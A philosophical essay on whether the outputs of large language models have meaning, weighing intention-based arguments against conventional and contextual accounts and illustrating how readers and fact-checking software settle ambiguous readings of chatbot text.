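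The remaining possibility is that the model itself intended the name for Robespierre. On the standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for someone, and LLMs could do the same if they have intentions. For this reason, Lederman and Mahowald are tempted to attribute attitudes to LLMs, although they defend derived meaning for most LLM output. They point out that interpretationism would let them do so without supposing that LLMs are conscious. They treat the new names as some evidence for attitudes, but not proof, and have some sympathy for the alternative view that the invented names are meaningless while the rest of the text is meaningful. Grindrod describes a similar middle position, based on Evans's work, on which LLMs can use existing names meaningfully but cannot introduce new ones.

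Their argument against the prompt writer is questionable. They hold that a string of random words means nothing even if it looks like a sentence. By that standard, a prompt produced by chance is not a request, and it is no longer obvious that "Marion Starlight" in the reply refers to anyone. In the actual case, two people had asked for a new name for a real person, and their request determined how the answer should be read.

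Stone and Stojnić reply that intentions don't settle what a new name refers to even when a person invents it. Suppose a friend plays the same game and produces the same description of Marion Starlight, but she is trying to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and has muddled her facts. They think her text is still about Robespierre. Not everyone will agree, since it is also natural to say that she has made false statements about Barras. Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, the example shows only that she can fail to name the person she had in mind. She still meant to name somebody, so it doesn't show that a name could refer without any intention behind it.

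A reader can identify Robespierre from the output in any case. People have long used the phrases "Committee of Public Safety" and "Thermidorian Reaction", and these phrases, together with the other details, fit only one man. She can then check whether he wrote such a pamphlet, just as she could if the output had said "this person" instead of "Marion Starlight".

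## The argument that outputs are meaningless and readers supply the meaning

A reader can work out that "Marion Starlight" is Robespierre, even though Lederman and Mahowald had trouble finding anyone whose intentions gave the name that reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the same trouble affects every word an LLM outputs. They accept that chatbots are useful and that their text is fluent. Their argument is short:

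1. Words have a meaning on an occasion of use only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. LLMs do not have those attitudes.
3. Therefore, the outputs of LLMs have no meaning.

The argument counts truth conditions as part of meaning. If it is right, the sentence Ana read about the last train to Toledo was neither true nor false. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would be true when Ana says it to Ben, but the same words would not be about Madrid when a chatbot outputs them.

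### Sita and the bat

The case for requiring intentions starts with ambiguous words. Sita sees a piece of sporting equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally suppose that she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her remark false, even though it would be true on her listeners' reasonable interpretation. They infer that her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant.

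They find the same dependence in sentences without an ambiguous word. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", readers most naturally take "she" to be Maya. But if Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, readers can easily take "she" to be Sita. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other boys of his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. When an LLM outputs such a sentence, they argue, nothing determines which comparison applies unless the output inherits it from the user's prompt. That exception covers a lot of ordinary use. Ana, for example, had already given the city and the evening in her question.

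Sita's case is persuasive, but her intention is not the only possible explanation. On Stone and Stojnić's account, she said something false because she selected the word for the animal from her mental vocabulary. Both accounts predict that she spoke falsely, and they make different predictions only when a speaker selects a word she did not intend. In the example of the quiz contestant who said "rats" for "cats", the judges based their decision on the word the contestant said.

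Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a case in which Sita's own thoughts do not determine what she says. She overhears the sentence about the bat without learning which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They hold that the content of her report depends on the earlier speaker's intentions, and that Sita may not know what that content is. They think such uses are rare, but the case shows that someone can produce a word with a definite meaning when nothing in her mind picks out that meaning. They would add that Sita is deferring to the earlier speaker and that an LLM cannot defer, which raises again the dispute over Kripke's condition on passing on a name.

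### From ambiguous words to every word

Suppose that only a speaker's intention can settle whether "There is a bat in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. When an LLM produces the sentence, there may then be no fact about which reading is correct, but it does not follow that the sentence is meaningless. If the window is empty, the sentence is false on both readings, and a reader can see this without choosing between them. Many other sentences have only one plausible reading.

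Hattiangadi and Schoubye anticipate this objection and offer a more general argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. They get their meanings from conventions, which differ from place to place. In Canada a boot is something to wear, but in Britain it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. People communicate successfully only if they arrive at the same reading. So if Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention has to determine which variety of English she is speaking. But she cannot use the sentence to talk about part of a car to Canadians in Toronto, who would have no chance of understanding it that way.

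Almost everyone in this debate accepts that marks get their meaning from conventions, and that conventions depend on people who have intentions. They disagree about whether each producer of a sentence must also have the right attitudes. The "boot" example shows that something must settle which of two candidate conventions applies, but not that only the producer's intention can settle it. If a British driver asks a chatbot where his spare wheel is and it outputs "in the boot", his question and his car both point to British English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would treat these as clues to what a speaker intends, but the chatbot has no intention for them to reveal. Their opponents think that conventions, history and setting can fix the meaning without an intention. Sita's examples can't be used to decide between these views, because she has both an intention and a setting whenever she speaks.

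### Whether an LLM could have implicit intentions

A child can speak English well without having the concept of a convention, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require speakers to have explicit thoughts about what their words mean. Implicit attitudes are enough. Sita has two concepts, one for the animal and one for the equipment, which correspond to the two words spelled "bat". If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention to talk about the animal consists in the role that thought plays in producing her words.

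This standard is fairly low, and an LLM might seem able to meet it. They deny that it can, partly on the grounds that an LLM uses the same vector for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the starting vector, which the program then changes to suit the context, as explained in the discussion of transformers above.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) examines how such changes affect the output. The researchers gave three models, with 117 million to 32 billion adjustable settings, pairs of sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". At each layer they compared the two vectors for the shared word, and what the model would predict next. The vectors differed most in the middle layers and partly converged in the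 late ones, while the predictions differed most at the end. The researchers then copied a vector from one sentence into its partner partway through the processing and let the model finish. This shifted the model's predictions towards those for the sentence the vector came from, even in late layers, where the two vectors looked more alike.

Some of the test sentences are less useful than others because models of this type build a word's vector only from that word and the words before it. "Grizzly" can therefore affect "bear", but in "The bank of the river was muddy" the model has processed only "The" when it reaches "bank". One pair in the copying experiment, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", differs only after "bank", so any effect in that pair must come from a later position. The results are good evidence that internal states that vary with context drive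 the output, but weaker evidence that a model has two separate entries for "bank".

Even so, a state that varies with the sense of a word and helps to explain the output is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for. They can reply that such a state reflects which tokens tend to occur together and has nothing to do with bats or banks. This reply is serious, but the claim about a single vector no longer supports it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, cautions the other side that finding contents inside a network would not by itself show that its text has meaning, since a parrot's brain can represent things in the world even if the words the parrot repeats mean nothing.

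Hattiangadi and Schoubye have other reasons for denying that LLMs have implicit attitudes. Developers train transformers on text, images, brain scans and proteins, and in each case the program receives only numbers. They argue that the program therefore has no way of knowing whether it is processing language or the brain activity of a fish. But a similar argument would apply to people, whose brain cells receive electrical and chemical signals with no label showing whether they began as speech or as light.

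They also compare how Sita and an LLM answer a question. Asked how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University, Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is near the station. She answers as she does because of these beliefs and her wish to be sincere. An LLM computes which tokens are likely to come next and picks among them partly at random. Sita could also choose different words, but all her options would express the same thing, whereas an LLM may give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions.

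A model can give different answers to the same prompt, but this randomness cannot be what deprives its output of meaning. Engineers control the randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not say that the text acquires a meaning when an engineer turns the temperature down to zero. Their stronger point is that training rewards the program for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about tokens. This inference depends on whether a system could become very good at predicting text about trains without representing anything about trains, which is part of the wider dispute over model beliefs.

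### The octopus, pictures and tools

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that LLMs are trained only on text and so have no information about the things words refer to. The best-known version of this argument comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They understood meaning in terms of communicative intentions and argued that no system could learn it from the forms of words alone. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one islander. It can manage small talk, but it cannot help build a coconut catapult or give useful advice when a bear attacks the other islander, because it has never encountered anything the words stand for.

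Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied that part of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and ideas. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea explains that, on their view, a system that had learned how big relates to small, and safe to dangerous, could at least suggest a smaller coconut. The reply looks strongest for logical words. Suppose an LLM always moves from two sentences to the same sentences joined by "and", and back again, as the rules of logic allow. Someone who thinks a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning will conclude that the LLM's "and" means the same as everyone else's.

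Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the example of an AND gate, an electronic component whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on. The gate has the structure of "and", but nobody thinks it joins statements. They conclude that this structure amounts to the logical "and" only if the items it joins already express propositions, and they deny that an LLM's sentences do. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on structure alone, but it is less effective against someone who also relies on the word's history, because the "and" in an LLM's output, unlike the gate, comes from texts in which people were joining statements.

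"Purely textual" no longer describes the chatbots people use in 2026. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and give chatbots tools for searching the web and running code. Suppose one of these systems receives a blurred photograph of Sita's window. It classifies the cricket bat as an animal, outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" and recommends calling a wildlife rescue service. We would naturally call this sentence false, for much the same reason as Sita's. Here, something outside the text has influenced which "bat" the system produced.

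Pictures answer only part of the argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye distinguish their argument from Bender and Koller's, and they accept that a speaker can talk about Aristotle without any contact with him. They think LLMs lack the intention to talk about one thing rather than another, and a camera does not obviously provide that. Stone and Stojnić, who disagree with them about meaning, are just as doubtful that newer systems have communicative intentions. Retrieved documents and step-by-step reasoning limit what a chatbot outputs, but in their view the same learned preferences still select the text, and this machinery even makes intentions harder to attribute. An interpretationist would probably draw the opposite conclusion about a system that searches for a train, books a seat and corrects the booking when it fails, because goals explain that behaviour well.

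### The ant's trail

Anyone who holds that outputs are meaningless has to explain why they seem meaningful and how people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Putnam, in which an ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant has not said anything, and the trail has no meaning in English. But if Sita sees it, she will probably read it as a sentence, even if she knows how it got there, and think of the animal or the sports equipment, whichever comes to mind. They say she is effectively pretending that a competent English speaker produced the marks, and they call the meaning she attributes through this pretence "ersatz meaning". If pressed, she would agree that the trail itself means nothing.

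They think people read chatbots in the same way. Someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and the output is "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." She takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the sentence would be irrelevant to her question and obviously false. On their view, she has not understood the output correctly, since there was nothing to understand, but she has acquired a true belief about bats. Readers make the same assumptions about the text as they do about human speech, including that whoever produced it is rational and cooperative, and this usually leads them to a useful reading.

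The ant example is better at explaining why a string can seem meaningful than at explaining learning. If Sita looked up from the sand and found a bat in the window, that would be an astonishing coincidence. A chatbot, by contrast, is right about bats because people who knew about bats wrote many of its training texts, and training preserved enough of what they wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this explanation of the chatbot's reliability and still deny that it gives the text a meaning, but then the chatbot is no longer much like the ant.

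Bender took a harder line in a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when LLM output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared an LLM to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that draws its answers from the same small set whatever the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cannot agree, because they call the utility of LLMs "unquestionable", and a toy whose answers were unrelated to the questions would not be useful for finding out about bats.

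### Mallory's make-believe

Mallory also accepts that chatbot text is literally meaningless, at least according to most philosophical theories of what gives words their meaning. But he denies that its readers are confused. He thinks they are playing a game of make-believe, a notion he takes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. In such a game, objects serve as props that determine what the players are to imagine. A banana can be the dagger that kills Caesar in a play, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Walton thought that a text could be a prop too. If cracks in a rock spelled out a story about three bears by chance, people could enjoy the story while knowing that nobody wrote it. For Mallory, a chatbot's sentences are props of this kind, and the chatbot is a character who says things only within the game.

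People can use make-believe to learn facts. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where a real town is. Mallory thinks using a pocket calculator works the same way. No person wrote the answer on its display, and the calculator doesn't understand numerals. But the user treats the marks as numerals, and because they reliably match the results of correct arithmetic, she learns the sum. Similarly, if someone reports that Siri says a film starts at eight, her statement is literally false on this view, but her friends ignore the pretence and learn when the film starts.

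Mallory argues that users are more plausibly engaged in make-believe than deluded on a massive scale, which he takes to be the alternative. His example is Weizenbaum's secretary. If she had really believed that the chatbot DOCTOR was an intelligent being, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He thinks it more likely that she just wanted privacy. He grants that some users are deluded, and he meant his theory to apply only to the chatbots that existed when he wrote.

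A reader can also interpret a sentence without any view of who or what produced it, so delusion and make-believe are not the only possibilities. Mallory's own example of a person who argues with a Twitter bot, thinking it is human, is a problem for his view. As Mallory says, that person is not playing a game, but he understands the bot's posts as well as somebody who knows what it is. A third reader, who can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the posts, will interpret them the same way. This is also a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye if they think people can read such text only by pretending.

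If reading "2" on a calculator's display counts as make-believe, then so does reading almost any sign that no one wrote for the occasion. It then becomes hard to say how make-believe differs from giving the marks their ordinary meaning.

### Illusion and agreement about truth conditions

Before any of these accounts, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that people tend to read text in their own language as conveying somebody's meaning and intent, whether or not it does. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to what they mean. If one side of an exchange has no meaning to convey, they argued, the other side's comprehension "is an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". Bender told the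 University of Washington's news service that a language model produces text that seems coherent but "has no idea what it's saying".

An illusion need not involve a false belief. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and a reader who knows exactly how an LLM works will still find its sentences intelligible. Mallory's objection about mass delusion is therefore not a decisive reply to Bender and colleagues. But "illusion" describes some parts of the experience better than others. Ana may have an illusion that somebody is advising her about trains. Her reading of "21:50" as a time is different, because other English speakers would read it the same way and could all check it against the same timetable.

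Those who deny that outputs have meaning rely on such readings themselves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define hallucinations as outputs that are false "on their most natural interpretation". Bender can call an output correct by chance only if she reads it as something that could be correct. Mallory thinks it obvious that a user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the output "Ouagadougou" has acquired knowledge. Stone and Stojnić would describe all three cases in nearly the same way, but they think the sentence itself has the truth conditions. For the others, "the sentence is false" has to be short for something like "the sentence is false if we read it as English". The practical consequences for Ana, who missed her train, are the same on either account.

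### Whether the dispute has to be settled first

Leighton starts from this kind of agreement in *Do LLMs Speak?*. He borrows a strategy from the philosopher of science Arthur Fine, who noticed that people who disagree about whether scientific theories describe reality still rely on the same successful theories in practice. Leighton thinks that philosophers with rival theories of meaning likewise agree about much of what people do with language, such as responding to what others say, clearing up misunderstandings and correcting mistakes. Philosophers then add requirements, such as communicative intentions or causal contact with things. Leighton proposes leaving out each requirement until someone shows that it is needed for a particular purpose.

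In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for and gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. She says she meant Paris, Texas, and the next output mentions a replica of the tower with a cowboy hat on top. Anyone can describe how the exchange went wrong and how it recovered without deciding whether the LLM intended to communicate anything.

Leighton replies to the charge of meaninglessness that maps and written notices have no minds either, and he thinks they come to be about the world because people use, dispute and revise them. He adds that a community must be entitled to treat something as a description, so that not everything it treats that way counts as one. Others must be able to challenge the claim, its users must withdraw it if it proves wrong, and evidence such as an observation or an instrument reading must be able to count against it. If someone says that a train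 arrives at three and none has come by a quarter past, people have to stop relying on the statement. If a village read ants' trails as news, its readings would soon prove unreliable, and the villagers would not be entitled to keep treating the trails as descriptions.

Leighton's approach suits a reader like Ana, who wants to know whether a departure time is right, but it is less neutral than he suggests. The view that use and correction are enough for content is a theory of meaning, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject. They would say that a map has content because a mapmaker intended it to show something. Leighton partly allows for this by saying that whether outputs are really about the world depends on which theory one adopts. He also takes it as common ground that LLMs have no mental states, which Cappelen and Dever deny. A reader can set belief aside and use his method without that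 assumption.

Stone and Stojnić are less willing to leave the matter open. They consider how people would have to talk if the meaning of chatbot text were merely apparent. Critics could no longer say that ChatGPT's output misdescribed Guinzburg's essay. They would have to say that readers tend to interpret the output as a description of an essay and are misled when they do. Stone and Stojnić find this cumbersome, and they warn that anyone who takes it far enough could conclude that all meaning, including in human speech, is "merely in the eye of the beholder". People also produce words that don't match what they have in mind, as the doctor did when he sent the nurse a message meant for his child.

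Hattiangadi and Schoubye can resist part of this. The doctor meant something by "test", whereas the ant had nothing in mind, so a theory that requires only some implicit intention can treat them differently. But Sita's case was supposed to show that a specific intention fixes what a speaker has said. If that is right, the doctor who pointed at Room 9 with Mary in mind gave an instruction about Mary, and the nurse who treated Jane did not follow it. Most people would say the nurse did follow it. Judgements about what speakers have said seem to follow the speaker's intention in some cases and the public circumstances in others, so Sita's case alone cannot support a general rule.

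Stone and Stojnić also imagine three systems that produce the same conversation with Guinzburg, word for word. In the first, a crowd of very fast human workers writes the replies. In the second, a simple program finds relevant passages and joins them with light paraphrasing. The third is an actual LLM. On the traditional view, only the workers' replies have meaning in the full sense. The paraphrasing program's replies have at most the meaning its designers' purposes give them, and philosophers disagree about the LLM's. Yet the invented quotations are equally wrong in all three, and a developer would want to remove them from each. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that outputs can look the same to a reader without having the same meaning, since an ant's trail could match a handwritten note letter for letter.

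That answer is consistent, but it gives developers no useful guidance. Stone and Stojnić consider someone who grants that chatbots produce English words but denies that they can refer to anything with a pronoun. She might recommend that chatbots avoid pronouns. ChatGPT's excuse to Guinzburg for not mentioning Madonna or Instagram, "because I never saw them", would then become "because I never saw specific references like Madonna or Instagram". This change would make the excuse longer without making it more honest.

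## How readers choose a reading when there is no belief to consult

ChatGPT's output included a promise to judge Guinzburg's essays by "reading them", and she took "them" to refer to the essays and carried on. Philosophers who disagree about whether the pronoun referred to anything would have read it the same way. All these readers already know the words and the grammar, so they don't have to decipher the output as Davidson's interpreter deciphered Kurt's German. A speaker's beliefs could help them only where a sentence still has more than one possible reading.

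People who know little about each other often rely on standard usage. In Davidson's examples from *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, a speaker ordering a crate of lemons or directing a taxi driver may know so little about her listener that she can only assume he will take her words in the usual way. A reader can likewise assume that the words in a text have their usual meaning without knowing what sort of mind, if any, produced it.

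### From the words to a truth condition

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her nephew Leo is five, 118 centimetres tall and new to cricket. His eight-year-old sister owns two bats, a long one with a blue handle and a shorter one with a red handle. The aunt asks whether Leo needs a bat of his own, and the output is "No. He is tall, so he can share the bat with the red handle." To work out what would make the longer sentence true, she goes through six steps, probably without noticing:

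1. **Identify the language.** She wrote in English, and the output is in English. The same letters can belong to more than one language or dialect. "Gift" means poison in German, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention that "football" has different meanings in Britain and Canada. The user's question normally shows which one applies.
2. **Parse the sentence.** "Share the bat with the red handle" looks like "share the bat with his sister", but people share things with sisters and not with handles. The phrase must describe the bat, and the aunt had mentioned a bat like that.
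3. **Settle ambiguous words.** "Bat" could mean an animal, but the conversation is about cricket.
4. **Find what the pronouns refer to.** "He" is Leo, the only male person in the earlier text.
5. **Fill in context-dependent words.** "Tall" needs a comparison. People usually compare children with others of the same age, and the aunt gave Leo's age.
6. **State the truth condition.** The sentence is true if and only if Leo is tall for a five-year-old and can therefore share his sister's red-handled cricket bat.

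The aunt can work out what the chatbot's answer means from her own question, the earlier text and the normal use of the words, without having to ask whether the chatbot believes that Leo is tall. She would use the same clues with a human adviser, though she could also ask him which bat he meant.

Readers do not always take the steps in this order. Davidson quotes a Shakespeare sonnet in which someone is painted "in Grecian tires". A modern reader may first see that the line is a compliment and only then work out that "tires" means attire.

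Researchers have built a similar procedure into software that prepares chatbot answers for fact-checking. *WildClaims* (2025) gives the example "It was released in 2010", which nobody can check without earlier text showing that "it" is the first iPad. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a program that uses an LLM to break an answer into separate claims. When a sentence has more than one reading, the LLM uses the question and the surrounding text to judge whether a group of readers would probably agree on one. Because the standard is agreement among readers, Claimify can apply it without estimating what the chatbot believed.

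Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. An LLM judged that 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the original sentence, its context and the question. The researchers checked this judge on 80 claims from Claimify and three rival programs, and disagreed with it on five. The result shows that Claimify seldom adds anything the text does not support. The researchers left measuring how often it notices an ambiguity for later work.

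Some claims need more context than others to be read correctly. Suppose an answer includes the claim that John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, supported government regulations. A checker who shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations" may find that he opposes regulating healthcare and wrongly conclude that the answer was false. But a claim that "the court" helped Bush become president by stopping the Florida recount needs no added context, since only the United States Supreme Court fits the description.

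### A calculation for "bat"

The clues in a conversation are often so strong that the reader hardly notices choosing a reading. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, someone asks whether any mammals can fly and gets the output "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, is applied here with invented numbers to show how the reader could choose.

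Suppose that 30% of uses of the noun "bat" are about the animal and 70% are about sports equipment. Suppose also that a context like this one, with its question about flying mammals and its description of the bat as a mammal, surrounds 2% of the uses about the animal but only one in 100,000 of the uses about equipment. The reader multiplies each share by the chance of the context:

Animal: 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006

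Equipment: 0.7 × 0.00001 = 0.000007

She then divides the result for the animal by the total:

0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.000007) ≈ 0.999

The equipment reading started with more than twice the animal reading's share and ended with almost none. The exact starting shares matter little. Even if only one use in a hundred were about the animal, the same context would raise the animal reading's share to about 0.95.

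With a human speaker, 0.999 could be the probability that she was thinking of an animal. When the reader sets belief aside, 0.999 is the proportion of uses of "bat" in similar contexts that are about the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept the arithmetic and still deny that the chatbot's sentence has a correct reading.

The calculation still depends partly on what English speakers in general believe. They seldom write that a cricket bat is a mammal, largely because nobody believes it. The reader can rely on this whatever she thinks about the chatbot.

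### Three rules and a false sentence about Peano

The calculation uses the most probable conventional reading, the one most likely given how people use the words in similar contexts. A reader who instead applies Davidson's principle of charity to a single output, with no speaker to consider, will choose whichever reading makes the sentence true.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose a different rule, that readers should choose the interpretation with the greatest expected benefit to their own knowledge, other things being equal. They think an output has no meaning to discover, so the aim is to get the most out of pretending that it has one. On their view, a reader who took "bat" to mean sports equipment rather than the flying mammal would be making a poor choice, but she would not be misunderstanding anything. Cappelen and Dever use a similar rule to argue that outputs do have meanings, and Hattiangadi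 and Schoubye say they are unsure what justifies that stronger claim.

The three rules give the same reading of the bat example but different readings of the output "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", which is false because Gödel proved it.

| Rule | "A bat is a mammal" | "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" |
|---|---|---|
| Charity, applied to one sentence | The animal, because this makes the sentence true | Gödel, because this makes the sentence true |
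| Greatest benefit to the reader's knowledge | The animal, because the other reading is obviously false and teaches her nothing | Depends on what she knows and what she counts as a benefit |
| Most probable conventional reading | The animal, because people use "bat" this way in such contexts | Peano, because people do not use his name for Gödel |

If a teacher reads "Peano" as referring to Gödel, his interpretation hides the mistake. He may then pass the text on to students who will think it refers to Peano.

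The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it misleading to describe Davidson's principle of charity as maximising agreement, because an interpreter should attribute a false belief when what she knows about the speaker makes this more reasonable. Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017) adds that an interpreter can sometimes keep a speaker rational only by attributing false beliefs to him. For example, if she knows that Luke learned about Peano from a bad article, she can see why he would have a false belief about Peano. A reader who sets belief aside cannot explain a chatbot's errors this way, so she loses the part of charity that stops her from reinterpreting errors as truths.

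The greatest-benefit rule gives less predictable results. A student who has never heard of the incompleteness theorem has no reason to think of Gödel, so she will take the name "Peano" at face value and acquire a false belief. Her teacher, who knows who proved the theorem, would learn nothing new by reading "Peano" as Gödel, but from the ordinary reading he would learn that the chatbot is unreliable about logic. The rule favours the ordinary reading if he counts that as a benefit, and neither reading if he counts only knowledge about logicians. The choice depends on the reader's situation, but the student and the teacher need to agree about what the sentence means before they can discuss whether it is true.

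The conventional rule excludes reading "Peano" as a name for Gödel. People do not use the name that way, so that reading starts with a share of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by the probability of the context. The reader doesn't need to be an expert. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss Putnam's example of people who cannot tell elms from beeches. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false, because the word applies to the trees that experts call beeches. By the same convention, if a chatbot labels a photograph of an elm as a beech, its output is false, even if the user would never notice.

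Names shared by several places or things need more care. Ana asked her chatbot about trains from Madrid, and it gave the wrong time for the last train to Toledo. If a train to Toledo, Ohio, happened to leave at exactly that time, a charitable reader could make the sentence true by taking it to be about Ohio. But Ana's question had already settled that the sentence was about the Spanish city. Readers can avoid excessive charity by choosing a reading first and checking the particular fact afterwards. The separation is not perfect, since general knowledge also helps them choose a reading, as it did with flying mammals.

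Even with human speakers, people do not always choose the most sensible reading. Stone and Stojnić report that hearers of the sentence about Thatcher, Reagan and Bush still find it hard to connect "her" with Thatcher after the speaker explains that "her" meant Thatcher. If they are right, hearers can imagine a sensible reading that the grammar does not allow.

Software can also interpret a response too charitably. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM breaks a response into claims and a smaller program compares each claim with a source document. The LLM is instructed to copy the claims word for word, so that the second program does not test "silently corrected paraphrases". If the LLM replaced "Peano" with "Gödel" while copying, it would remove the error the system is supposed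 to find.

Copying "It was released in 2010" exactly does not make it easier to check. Claimify addresses this by putting inferred material in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." A human reader can likewise mentally fill in context from the conversation, provided she does not replace what the sentence already contains.

### Malapropisms

When a speaker uses the wrong word, its standard meaning can mislead the hearer. Davidson's examples include "We're all cremated equal", from the radio writer Goodman Ace, and a remark by the television character Archie Bunker about needing a few laughs "to break up the monogamy". Hearers easily recover "created" and "monotony" by noticing that the ordinary reading is absurd and looking for a similar-sounding word that fits.

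Davidson thought that these jokes revealed a serious problem for the idea that people communicate by following shared conventions. He distinguished a hearer's prior theory, which is how she is prepared to interpret a speaker before he opens his mouth, from her passing theory, which is how she actually interprets him on this occasion. His argument runs as follows:

1. Communication succeeds when the hearer's passing theory is the one the speaker intends her to use.
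2. A passing theory can include uses that nobody learned in advance, such as "cremated" for "created".
3. What people do learn in advance goes into their prior theories, which differ from person to person and do not have to match.
4. So what people share when they understand each other is not something they learned beforehand, and what they learned beforehand is not necessarily something they share.

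Davidson concluded that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have supposed. He also held that no strict rules lead to a passing theory. Hearers reach one through "wit, luck, and wisdom", with help from their vocabulary, grammar and some rules of thumb.

Davidson doubted that anyone could state clear rules even for interpreting ordinary ambiguous words, although he accepted that context often determines the right reading. His doubt is a fair warning against treating the six steps as a complete set of instructions. But his own examples show why the steps are a good place to start, since a hearer finds "cremated equal" absurd only because she knows what "cremated" normally means.

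Suppose a chatbot summarises a constitution and outputs "All citizens are cremated equal." A reader can work out "created" the same way Ace's audience did, from the absurdity of the sentence, the similar sound and the familiar phrase. She needs no belief about the chatbot to do this. It is harder to say what the sentence means. Davidson would say that "cremated" literally means created when Ace uses it, because Ace intends his hearers to take it that way and can expect them to succeed. That explanation doesn't apply to the chatbot's sentence if nobody intended anything by it.

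Green (2001), in *Davidson's derangement*, argues that malapropisms never required it, because the distinction between what words mean and what speakers mean by them is enough. On this account, Ace's words are about cremation, but he uses them to communicate something about equality. The account fits the case of the quiz contestant who said "rats" instead of "cats" and lost the point. It also gives a simple description of the chatbot's case, in which the sentence is about cremation and the reader corrects it much as she would a misprint.

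Correcting a text is different from reading it, and a careful reader records both the reading and the correction. Suppose a chatbot gives a dose of 500 milligrams when the dose on the leaflet is 50. The extra zero looks like a slip, and the reader may guess the correct figure at once. The sentence is still false, and she should not report that the chatbot got the dose right. She has even less reason to correct "Peano" to "Gödel", since the names do not sound alike and the sentence makes sense as a mistaken claim about history.

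Some unusual uses of words are nicknames rather than mistakes, and Davidson points out that each new nickname also changes how people interpret one another. If Leo's aunt tells the chatbot that the family calls the long blue bat "the oar", and it then outputs "The oar is too heavy for him", she can tell that the sentence is about the bat from what she wrote earlier, without asking what the chatbot intended.

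### When two readings fit equally well

Sometimes readers can't resolve an ambiguity from context. Metropolitansky and Larson consider a sentence that credits AI with advances in "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." It may mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or that it advanced renewable energy at Company A and sustainable agriculture at Company B. If the text also said that Company A makes solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would match each company with its own field. But if it only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", readers have no basis for choosing. Claimify, their claim-extraction system, then labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of it are clear.

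That is a sensible precaution for a fact-checker, but it does not settle whether the sentence has a definite truth condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it has none, because no intention selects a reading. They observe that we normally expect a human speaker to intend a particular reading. If Sita knew only that the thing in the window was one kind of bat or the other, her announcement that a bat was stuck there would be very strange. Nothing guarantees that a chatbot's output meets this expectation.

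Stone and Stojnić's approach allows a sentence to have a definite truth condition that the reader cannot discover. On their view, the two readings of a sentence such as the one about Phil and Stanley belong to two different underlying structures that look the same on the screen. If something in the program's processing determined which structure it produced, the sentence would have the corresponding truth condition. Mandelkern and Linzen are more willing to accept that nothing may settle what an LLM's words refer to. They suggest that an LLM may belong to many communities of speakers at once, because its training texts come from so many, and that this could leave the reference of its words quite indeterminate. They add that the same is plausibly true of people on a smaller scale.

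A reader can still learn a good deal from the sentence about the two companies if she considers how each reading would fare:

- If AI advanced both fields at both companies, the sentence is true on either reading.
- If it did nothing for renewable energy at Company A, the sentence is false on either reading.
- If it advanced only renewable energy at Company A and only agriculture at Company B, the sentence is true on one reading and false on the other.

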